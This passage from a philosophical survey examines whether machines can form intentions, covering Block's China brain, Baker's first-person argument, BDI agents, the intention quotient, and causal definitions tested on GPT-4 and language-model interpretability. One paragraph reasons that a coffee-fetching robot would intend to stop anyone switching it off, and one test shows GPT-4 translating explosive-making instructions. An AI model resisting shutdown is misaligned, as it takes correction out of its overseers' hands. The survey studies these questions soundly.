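In the version of the China brain described earlier, each citizen does the job of one neuron. Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, starts instead with a group of little men inside a hollow head. Lights show sensory input, buttons work the muscles, and a card on the wall shows a letter. One man's only job is to wait until the card reads G and light I<sub>17</sub> comes on, then press button O<sub>191</sub> and change the card to M. Together the men carry out the kind of instruction table that Putnam used to define mental states. Block then replaces them with a billion people in China, who carry two-way radios and read the letter from satellites overhead. For an hour, they control a human-looking body as your brain would control yours.

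In Block's version, one letter stands for the entire state of the system, so no separate part need correspond to a plan. In the neuron version, each citizen imitates a neuron, so whatever feature of Anna's brain makes up her plan to catch the train has a counterpart in the pattern of telephone calls. The neuron version is therefore the better test of whether the right organisation is enough for intention.

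Block doubts that his system has any mental states, and especially that it has experiences. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson note that some people who use the example grant that the system has beliefs and desires, since it moves the body in purposeful ways, and deny only that it feels anything. On this view, the system could presumably intend to take an umbrella without feeling anything.

Block considers the reply that a lump of grey tissue seems just as unlikely to have experiences. He answers that we know brains can have them, because we have brains and experiences. He adds that the people in China were organised to mimic us, so we can explain the body's screams without supposing it is in pain. This second point is less convincing for intentions. The organisers' plan explains why the system works as Anna's brain does. But to explain why the body looks in the cupboard after finding the umbrella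 stand empty, we also have to mention the state that corresponds to her intention.

### Baker's argument

Suppose that a system's states really are about trains and umbrellas. It might still be unable to think of itself as the one who will catch the train or take the umbrella. The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues as follows:

1. To be an agent, an entity must be able to form intentions.
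2. To form intentions, an entity must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Baker grants, for the sake of argument, that computers have internal states with content, so her case doesn't depend on Searle's. She treats the first premise as a definition. For the second, she borrows an account of intention from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. On his account, to intend to do something is to be disposed to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought, though not necessarily in words.

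The first-person perspective is irreducible because thinking of yourself as "I" is different from thinking of yourself under any name or description. Baker imagines a New York multimillionaire called J. Johnson, whom kidnappers hit on the head and leave in Vermont. He loses his memory, works on a sheep farm, and reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed, so he now believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not.

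This difference affects what people do. Suppose Anna hears an announcement asking the owner of an umbrella to collect it from the ticket hall. She may agree that the owner should go back, but she won't form an intention to go until she realises the umbrella is hers.

Baker gives two main arguments for the third premise. One is that a program works by applying rules to information, and no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought that the person is oneself. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he did not conclude that he had killed Laius. The other is that a computer could make a mistake with "I" that a person can't. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose body she means. A computer could answer questions about itself correctly in the third person but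 answer as if it were another computer whenever it used the word "I". Baker concludes that a computer uses "I" only as a name, and that a machine scanning itself is just scanning a unit that happens to be itself.

We can test this with a cleaning robot. Suppose it sees a robot with a low battery in a mirror and reports that a robot in the hall needs charging, but goes on cleaning. When a sensor then registers that its own battery is low, it heads for the charger. To describe the change, we have to distinguish between representing a robot that happens to be itself and representing that robot as itself. Baker says this distinction never applies to machines. She could reply that the robot isn't self-conscious, and that may be true. But she would then have to explain why forming an intention takes self-consciousness and not just the kind of self-representation that sends the robot to its charger.

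Baker also concludes that if machines can't form intentions, they can't lie, make promises or be malevolent, because all of these require intentions.

### Berkich's reply

Don Berkich first strengthens Baker's third premise. To show that computers can't act, she has to show that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective, not just that today's machines do. Berkich doesn't claim to know how to program a first-person perspective. He mainly objects to the second premise, that forming an intention requires one.

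Berkich points out that Davidson explains acting with an intention without mentioning "I". Davidson requires only a desire and a belief that cause the action in the right way. Baker could reply that the belief must be that *I* will bring about what I want. Berkich answers that an agent can have a belief about itself without thinking of itself as "I", which requires self-representation but not self-consciousness.

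He also imagines Thog, a caveman who would lose precious seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger. This objection is weaker because Baker says an intention need not be in words and treats it as a disposition. Thog could be disposed to have the thought without stopping to rehearse it.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, also reject the claim that action requires "I" thoughts. They look for explanations of actions that mention no such thoughts, since one successful explanation would refute the claim. But this leaves a question about intentions that nobody has yet acted on, which Davidson's early account does not cover. If Anna decides tonight to catch tomorrow's train, something must make this a decision about what she will do, and not just about what some passenger will do. A robot that stored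 such a plan and used it to control its own wheels might meet this condition without any concept of "I".

Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a toy car that takes notched disks, each of which sets the car's route. Many machines gather information that no programmer gave them, through sensors or by trial and error. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose routes around obstacles. Berkich calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort", but admits that it takes further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

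Baker later moved some way towards this position. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which requires a concept of oneself, from a rudimentary one, which infants and dogs have. A dog that digs up its bone reasons from its own position in the world without a concept of itself. Berkich suggests that a machine might have minimal agency of the same kind. Baker reserved the robust perspective for persons, but Berkich notes that she did not explain how children develop it from the rudimentary one. If they acquire it by growing up rather than by inferring it from facts about themselves, the case of Oedipus does not show that a machine could never acquire it.

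### Whether aboutness depends on experience

A dog is probably conscious, and some philosophers think its states have content because of its consciousness, not its point of view. Galen Strawson, in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, argues that being in a state with intentionality means being aware of something, and that awareness requires experience. On his view, things without experience may contain representations, but they are never in states with intentionality. If an intention must have intentionality in this sense, the robot with a plan for the 8:15 has no intention unless it has experiences.

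Strawson requires less of a subject than Baker does in one respect. He accepts that a spider has intentionality if there is something it is like to be a spider, even if the spider has no concept of itself. A machine with simple experiences could therefore meet Strawson's requirement and still not be an agent by Baker's 1981 standard.

But Strawson's view is awkward for lasting intentions. He holds that only experiences really have mental content, and that standing beliefs are just dispositions. On Monday evening Anna decides to catch Tuesday's 8:15. When she is in a dreamless sleep at three in the morning, we would normally say that she still intends to catch it. If Strawson's view of beliefs also applies to intentions, her plan has no content of its own for most of the time that she has it. This is hard to reconcile with Bratman's account, on which the main role of an intention is to last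 from decision to action.

Most philosophers who base intentionality on consciousness accept a more moderate view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines it as the view that every intentional state either consists of experiences or gets its intentionality at least partly from them. Searle, for example, treats a standing belief as a disposition to have conscious states with related content. On a similar account of intentions, Anna can keep her plan while she sleeps because she would think consciously about the train if she woke up. On this account, a robot that never has experiences could not have such a plan.

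Terence Horgan and John Tienson defend the link between experience and intentionality by describing what experience is like. If you see a red pen on a table, the red looks like the colour of an object at a certain place, so the experience seems to be about an object before anyone interprets it. This is good evidence that experience can bring intentionality with it, but much weaker evidence that intentionality has no other source.

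Functionalists think it has other sources. A state in Lin's system can be about the ferry, they say, because of how ferries affect it, how it combines with other states, and how it guides her towards the pier. Dennett says that Searle confuses meaning something with being conscious of meaning it. Critics also object that if two people behaved identically and only one had experiences, we couldn't tell which of them really understood English, and natural selection couldn't favour one over the other. Searle fairly replies to such objections that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. But that reply doesn't show that experience is part of what we attribute. To show that about intentions, a defender would have to explain what is missing from a plan that guides action, excludes other options and is about the right train.

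The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the moderate view is a claim about all actual states with intentionality, not all possible ones. Some philosophers make stronger claims, but the moderate view alone does not show that a machine without experiences could never have intentions. If engineers built one that had intentions, the moderate view would be false.

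## Planning programs and learning agents: intention defined formally

Bratman's list of roles is too loose for programming a machine or checking whether it has intentions. For example, an intention resists reconsideration, but the list does not specify when an agent may give one up. AI researchers have therefore tried to define intention exactly, using logic, probability, or models of cause and effect. We can test each definition by asking whether Block's machine and Peacocke's Body, which take all their responses from a stored table, would have intentions under it.

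### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), build intention out of two simpler ideas, choosing a goal and being committed to it. Together these make a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

- it has the goal that *p* will be true at some later time;
- it believes that *p* is not true now; and
- it will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

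To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it and of having believed, just beforehand, that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If Anna intends to board the 8:15 but boards it thinking that it is a different train, she has not done what she intended.

The definition makes Bratman's idea of commitment precise. Hearing about the emptier 8:40 doesn't make Anna believe that she has caught the 8:15 or that she never will, so she keeps her goal. If the operator cancels the 8:15, she may drop the goal. This persistence also helps explain the other roles of intention. Because Anna's goal won't go away by itself, she has to look for ways to achieve it and avoid adopting goals that conflict with it.

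Cohen and Levesque also wanted their logic to allow agents to foresee side effects without intending them. In this logic, an agent's goals include whatever is true in all the futures it has chosen. The children die in every future that Strategic Bomber has chosen, so their deaths are among his goals in this weak sense. But their deaths are not a persistent goal, because he would drop that goal as soon as he learned that the school was empty, even though he could still find the children and kill them.

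This solution works only if he might change his mind about the facts. If nothing could shake his belief that the plant and the children will be destroyed together or not at all, he would never drop one goal without dropping the other, so the deaths would be a persistent goal. Yet he would still not be bombing the plant in order to kill the children.

This definition can also make a goal too persistent. Suppose Anna is going to York for a meeting, and the meeting is cancelled. She can still catch the 8:15, so the definition requires her to keep trying to catch it. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), call such an agent fanatically committed. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Levesque have a second version, in which a commitment is relative to a reason and the agent may also drop the goal when it stops believing that the reason holds.

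Even this version leaves out much of Bratman's theory. Bratman thought that people stick to their plans partly because they have limited time to think. An agent with unlimited time could recalculate everything each second, reach the same answer each time, and satisfy the definition without relying on an earlier decision. The definition also builds intention out of beliefs and goals, whereas Bratman argued that intention is a distinct state. Rao and Georgeff side with Bratman and treat intentions as separate from beliefs and desires. They describe intentions in his theory as partial plans that the agent is committed to carrying out.

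### Programs with a list of intentions

Programs in this tradition are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes a mobile robot whose control system represents its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so that it can reason about them and change them. The robot can start acting on a plan it has only partly worked out, much as Anna can decide on a train before she knows how she will get to the station.

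Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) remark in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that, with such a program, one only has to read the intentions off from where they are written in the code. Whether those entries are intentions depends on what they do, since a programmer can label any list "intentions". Suppose the entry "catch the 8:15" makes a BDI robot plan a route and turn down errands, and the robot stops doing both if we delete the entry. A single stored item then does much of what Bratman expected of an intention, and an inner-state theorist who doesn't also require consciousness or a first-person perspective has little reason to deny that it is one.

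The table in Block's machine has no such item, only separate rows. But this does not settle whether the machine has a persistent goal, because Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief and goal without defining either. An interpretationist will say that the machine believes there is no 8:15 once Anna has told it so, and that it then drops its goal exactly when the definition allows. An inner-state theorist will say that it never had any beliefs or goals. The definition relates intentions to beliefs and goals, but to apply it we must already know which systems have those.

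### The intention quotient

Many current systems have no list of intentions that someone could read. Programmers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to get more reward in future. This training produces a policy, a rule that gives the system's action in every situation. Cano Córdoba and colleagues proposed a way to look for evidence of intention in the policy, and *Towards Responsible AI* develops it further.

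The method needs a model of the environment that specifies which states the world can be in, which actions are available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each further state. A computer then works out three probabilities for the outcome we are interested in. *P*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of reaching it under the policy that does most to bring it about, *P*<sub>min</sub> is the probability under the policy that does most to avoid it, and *P*<sub>agent</sub> is the probability under the system's own policy. The intention quotient is:

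(*P*<sub>agent</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>) / (*P*<sub>max</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>)

To measure whether a system is trying to reach an outcome, we can take the probability of the outcome under its policy, subtract the probability under the worst possible policy, and divide by the difference between the best and worst policies. The quotient is 0 if the system does as much as possible to avoid the outcome and 1 if it does as much as possible to reach it. Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a crowded station, and we want to know whether it is trying to reach platform 4 before the 8:15 leaves. The worst policy would get it there in time with probability 0.02, the best with probability 0.82, and its own with probability 0.74. The quotient is (0.74 − 0.02) / (0.82 − 0.02) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9, which is strong evidence that the robot is trying to get there.

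A high quotient is weak evidence of intention if the system could hardly affect the outcome. Suppose the platform has no roof, and the robot will get wet with a probability between 0.70 and 0.75 whatever it does. If its own policy gives 0.745, the quotient is again 0.9, but nobody should conclude that the robot is trying to get wet. The method therefore also measures the difference between *P*<sub>max</sub> and *P*<sub>min</sub>, called agency. Agency is 0.80 for reaching the platform and 0.05 for getting wet.

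To assess a whole episode, we average the quotients of the states the system passed through, giving more weight to states with more agency. If a state with agency 0.80 has a quotient of 0.9 and a state with agency 0.05 has a quotient of 0.2, the weighted average is about 0.86, while a simple average would be 0.55. *Towards Responsible AI* also uses the quotient to define a version of Cohen and Levesque's commitment. A system is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high until the outcome is almost impossible or almost certain.

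The main demonstration is a simulated road accident in which a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing. A parked truck had hidden the pedestrian from view, and a puddle had made the road slippery. The researchers had programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided agency was at least 0.5. In the original accident the quotient was 0.73 but agency was only 0.18, so they could not draw a conclusion.

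They then varied the circumstances, for example by removing the truck or making the road less slippery, while keeping the car and the pedestrian on the same paths. With 20 variations added to the original accident, the quotient averaged 0.84 and agency reached 0.50, enough to conclude that there was evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. A cautious driver scored 0.14. A reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, which was still inconclusive after 100 versions of the accident.

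These results match how the researchers designed the three drivers, but they also depend on which policies we compare the system with. The researchers excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that never moves would be an unfair standard of caution. In the station example, excluding very timid robots might raise *P*<sub>min</sub> from 0.02 to 0.60. The robot's quotient would then fall from 0.9 to about 0.64, although its behaviour would be the same.

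The quotient also does not distinguish what a system aims at from what it merely brings about. Strategic Bomber's policy makes the children's deaths almost as likely as Terror Bomber's does, so both get a high quotient for killing them. Changing the circumstances can reveal the difference, but someone has to think of a suitable change. For example, if we move the school ten miles from the plant, Strategic Bomber still flies to the plant, and his quotient for killing the children falls.

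*Towards Responsible AI* also describes a car that misreads 30 speed-limit signs as 80. It accelerates to 80 kilometres an hour whenever it enters a 30 zone, so it shows evidence of speeding intentionally. Inspecting its beliefs might show that it is trying to drive at the speed limit. The thesis accepts that its method is limited because it does not model beliefs. It argues that the car's flaw is still worth detecting, because for other road users the car is equivalent to one that speeds on purpose.

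For the same reason, the method gives a stored table the same score as anything else that behaves the same way. A policy of the kind it assesses is a sort of table, with one action for each state. If the right response depends on what has happened before, we can include the history in the description of the state, as Block and Peacocke do. Peacocke's Body would then get the same quotient as the human it imitates. If the quotient were a definition of intention, it would be a pure version of the pattern view. *Towards Responsible AI* claims only that a high quotient is evidence of intention, and notes that a system acting at random might score highly by chance. Someone who thinks the Body has no intentions can therefore still use the quotient to assess a real car.

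### Would the agent still do it?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people lose interest in an action if they would get what they wanted from it anyway. Alice, for example, waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow without her help, she would not want to water them. On the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided the outcome were certain to happen under that other action.

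One of their examples separates an intended result from a side effect. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to Bob, the risk and trouble of starting the fire subtract 3, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is then worth 7 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he would get the money anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car would be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

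The full definition uses a causal model, which contains the agent's decision, the events that the decision may affect, and the agent's utility, a number that measures how good the result is for the agent. The model specifies how each of these depends on the others and on chance. A setting is one way in which all the chance factors could turn out. An agent with policy π intends to cause the outcome of a variable *O* in a setting *e* if there are an alternative policy π′, a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and a set of settings for each variable in *Y* (with *e* among those for *O*), such that:

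E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*, with *Y* fixed as under π]

The inequality compares the utility the agent can expect from its own policy, on the left, with what it could expect from the alternative if, in the chosen settings, the variables in *Y* still had the values its own policy would have given them. The inequality must also fail if we remove any variable from *Y* or any setting from its sets. For Bob, the inequality holds if we fix the money (7 ≤ 10) but not if we fix only the car. It also holds if we fix both, but it still holds when we remove the car, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

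The definition needs a set of variables because people often have several reasons for one action. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and the charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 7. If she would get one of the benefits anyway, not giving would be worth 4, and she would still give. If she would get two of them anyway, not giving would be worth 8, and she would not give. Any two of the benefits are therefore a smallest set that would make the donation pointless if she got them anyway. She intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a set, but she does not intend to get the newsletter, which belongs to none.

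The settings stop lucky results from counting as intended. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommendation algorithm that gets utility whenever a user keeps watching. It shows addictive videos and intends the user to watch them. But if the user falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm does not intend the watching that follows, because it would have happened whatever the algorithm had shown. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner implies that the algorithm does intend that watching if the sleeping user is the best possible result for the algorithm.

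The definition also makes the means to an end intentional. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, to work the espresso machine and, if someone tries to switch it off, to stop them. It could skip that last step if it would stay on anyway. Terror Bomber likewise intends the children's deaths, because he needs them to frighten the enemy. If the children were going to die anyway, he could call off his raid, but Strategic Bomber would be no more willing to call off his.

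Davidson's climber shows that the definition takes for granted that we know which behaviour is a decision. *The Reasons that Agents Act* discusses a similar case, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. It explains that Louis did not kill his uncle intentionally because he did not believe the pedestrian was his uncle. This explanation does not work for the climber, who knows whom he will drop. If we treat the loosening of his grip as a decision, then by the definition he intends to be rid of the weight, since he would have no reason to let go if the weight were going to disappear anyway. We can avoid this result only if we know, independently of the definition, that the loosening was not a decision.

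### Tests on a game-playing agent and on GPT-4

To apply this definition directly, we need to know the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to find out for a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a definition that refers only to behaviour. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if its policy changes when we fix that outcome in its environment, and if we have fixed no more than we needed to. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the original one for an agent that chooses the best policy under every possible change to its environment, provided that it would depart from the alternative policy only to gain utility.

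They first apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right to collect a coin. One group of agents had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of such an agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level. Giving it the coin did not change its policy, so it did not intend to get the coin, even though it had reliably collected coins throughout training. Agents that had trained with coins in many places did change course when a coin appeared in front of them, so they did intend to get it.

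This test is better than counting how often an agent succeeds, since both kinds of agent would have had excellent scores on the original levels. But the full definition requires checking every set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which the researchers could not do. The test therefore shows only that the coin was not enough by itself to explain why the first kind of agent ran to the end.

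Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that, in the first version, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

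In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user mentioned a banana at once, it stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a good choice, but if the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. GPT-4 therefore intended to make the user say "banana", not "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had.

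The definition worked less well in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Because its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a simple reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognised this all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the name appeared.

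Adding a sentence to a prompt stipulates that an outcome has happened, but it also gives the model new words to respond to. The same doubt applies to the aspirin test, since mentioning an ambulance may have made GPT-4 more willing to give medical advice even if it had no aim that the ambulance fulfilled. The banana test is more convincing because it includes the apple, a similar change that should make no difference and made none. All of these demonstrations used a few conversations, and the researchers treated any change in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy.

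The behavioural definition also applies very widely, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat behaviourally intends a room to be warm, because it stops turning on the boiler if we keep the room at 20 degrees by other means. They answer that the definition is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. This is close to Dennett's view that a thermostat and a person differ in degree.

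A stored table can also pass the behavioural test if its rows cover every way of fixing the outcome, because its responses will then change whenever a person's would. The original definition is harder to apply, because it concerns the agent's own model of what causes what. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent that acts almost optimally under enough changes to its environment must encode an approximately correct causal model of it. If the Body's responses were that good, an observer could work out such a model from them, but the computer on Mars would never use it. Ward and colleagues say their account assumes a system that we can understand as using a causal model. An interpretationist can say that the Body is such a system because it behaves as if it used a causal model, while an inner-state theorist will want to find that the computer itself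 uses one.

### Goals from a history of learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022), Patrick Butlin argues that whether a system has goals depends on its past. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learned to respond to some feature of its environment through an inner state that correlates with that feature. For example, a bird learns to eat red pellets because an inner state that occurs when it sees one becomes connected to pecking. Butlin thinks the theory is too broad because it also covers AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when given a picture of a panda, but it was not pursuing anything.

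Butlin contrasts AlexNet with a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. AlexNet's trainers gave it the right answer to each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. The game-playing program received only changes in its score as feedback, and each move affected the situation it faced next. To do well, it had to learn to make moves that earned nothing immediately but led to rewards later.

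It did this with a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow if the system takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the system moves its estimate in the direction of this error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a robot must pick up a key, which earns nothing, and then open a door, which earns 10. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. The first time the robot opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The robot now tends to pick up the key because doing so has led to the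 door.

For Butlin, a system is an agent, and has goals, if its outputs come from a process that includes learning and is therefore sensitive to the consequences of outputs. The system need not still be learning. If engineers stop the training, a robot that picks up the key still does so because of what it learned.

Suppose someone trains a second system to copy the first by showing it each state and the action the first system would take. The copy behaves exactly like the first. Butlin says the copy has no goals, because its own training never took account of what its actions led to. The consequences of actions explain its behaviour only because they shaped the examples it copied.

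The Martian table fails for a similar reason, since the Martians wrote it and the Body learned nothing. But Butlin counts R-Max, a program that also uses tables, as an agent. R-Max keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of how much reward each state brings. It fills in both from its own experience and looks several steps ahead before it acts. Peacocke's list contains finished responses, while R-Max's tables contain information that the program combines to work out what to do.

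However, the account has some odd consequences. If we copied a trained robot's memory exactly into a new robot that had learned nothing, the two would have the same behaviour and inner workings, yet it seems that only the original would owe its behaviour to its own learning. Butlin accepts a consequence of this kind for a chance replica like Davidson's Swampman, which he thinks would not be an agent at first. He also denies that a program is an agent if it plans using a model its programmers supplied. A BDI robot that got all its plans and facts from its programmers would then have no goals, even though its intentions were written in its code. Whether such an entry counts as an intention seems to depend more on how it guides the robot than on who put it there.

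This may not be a real conflict, because Butlin is explaining why we can judge an agent's actions by whether they serve its goals, not defining intention. He says his sense of "goal" does not cover what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Bratman requires an agent with an intention to have settled on something, and a system could have a goal in Butlin's sense without having done so.

Butlin also concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents, because their predictions during training did not affect what they had to predict next. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models on multi-step tasks, where earlier outputs affect later inputs. By Butlin's standard, these models are much better candidates for having goals.

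### Changing the stored goal

If neither behaviour nor history settles whether a system has an intention, the remaining option is to examine and alter its internal workings. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests of this kind to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". The tests would be applied to simple physical systems, living things and current AI, including language models and robots. The paper also proposes a research programme to find, measure and control the goals that AI systems represent.

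We can try this kind of intervention on the systems already described. If we change "catch the 8:15" to "catch the 8:40" in a BDI robot, it should plan a new route, accept errands it had refused and leave home later. If we change the reward R-Max expects in one state, its next calculation will use the new value in every plan that leads there. The Atari program is harder to test because it has no separate entry for its goal, only a network that estimates the value of each action in each state. Changing one of these estimates might alter a single move and leave the rest of its play unchanged, at least until it had learned from more games.

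Changing one entry in the Martian list alters one response and nothing else. An intervention can therefore distinguish two systems that behave identically, which neither the intention quotient nor the behavioural definition can do.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes how goals combine, which such tests could also look for. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can form the goal of running it without getting injured. Goals also combine with new knowledge, so a runner who learns that a shoe causes injuries will choose another pair. If we give a system a second goal and it satisfies both in a way that nobody had written down for it, we have good evidence that the two goals are separate states that work together. The list on Mars could produce the same behaviour only if the Martians had worked out the combination in advance.

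An interpretationist can accept all these results and still say that the Body has intentions, stored in an inconvenient form. But the results would matter to anyone who wants to correct a machine's aims, since it is practical to change one state but not to rewrite a whole table. The programmers of a BDI program know which entry to change because they wrote it, whereas researchers working on a trained network first have to find a state that functions as an intention, if there is one.

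## Language models that choose a rhyme in advance: states that work like intentions

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how the network converts each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers, then updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for earlier tokens. From the last token's final list, the network calculates how probable each possible next token is. The program then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

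Choosing the next word can require some idea of what comes after it. Anyone who writes "Anna took an" needs to know that the following word will begin with a vowel sound, as "umbrella" does. Many people still doubted that a language model would prepare for anything beyond the next token, because developers begin by training it to predict the next token in existing text. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes the resulting view that a model writes by making one local prediction after another. On this view, a model that completes a rhyme never aimed at it, and only reached a point where a rhyming word was likely.

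### Is the model a look-up table?

A more radical doubt is that the model only retrieves memorised text, much as Block's machine does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that this is a question about which algorithm the model runs. To answer it, we have to find out whether the model's internal states represent things and whether the model uses those states. Good answers can't settle the question, since Block's machine gives them too.

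According to Yetman, a state represents something if it meets four conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable the system to behave in a way that still works when circumstances change slightly, and the state must help cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who uses it to find her way, but not for someone who uses it only to soak up spilt milk.

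Two experiments from 2023 gave early evidence of such states. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those answers and failed on the other pairs. After much more training it got nearly all of the other pairs right, which it could not have done by looking up memorised answers. The researchers examined the network's internals and found that it represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations.

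The other experiment, by Kenneth Li and colleagues, used the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how the researchers trained a language model on lists of moves such as F5 and D6, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. It learned to output legal moves, although Othello has far too many possible games for it to memorise. Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small separate programs, to predict from the model's internal state whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues later showed that altering the model's internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts.

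The Othello model's method is less tidy than these results suggest. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that the model works out the position using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The researchers' best guess was that it doesn't also have a general procedure. But these rules are still very different from a table of game histories, because they can combine to describe positions that did not appear in the model's training data.

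More recent evidence shows that a model can use look-up as one step in a longer calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough total while another works out the last digit. The second pathway uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

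The model uses this fact for more than sums. For example, it helps the model predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. When the researchers substituted the internal state for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. In another test, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", partly through an internal representation of Texas and partly through a direct shortcut from Dallas. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

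Changing a row in Block's table changes only one reply, whereas one stored fact in Claude 3.5 Haiku contributes to many answers, and when researchers swap one intermediate result for another, the answer can change in a sensible way. Looking some things up therefore doesn't make the model a look-up table, just as knowing her multiplication tables by heart doesn't make Anna one.

However, all these representations concern how things are. The Othello model represents where the pieces stand, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represents which state Dallas is in. Yetman limits his account to such representations, which are like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, whereas an intention is like the shopper's list. To find an intention in a language model, we would need to find a state that represents what the model is going to write and helps cause it to write that.

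### "Rabbit" at the line break

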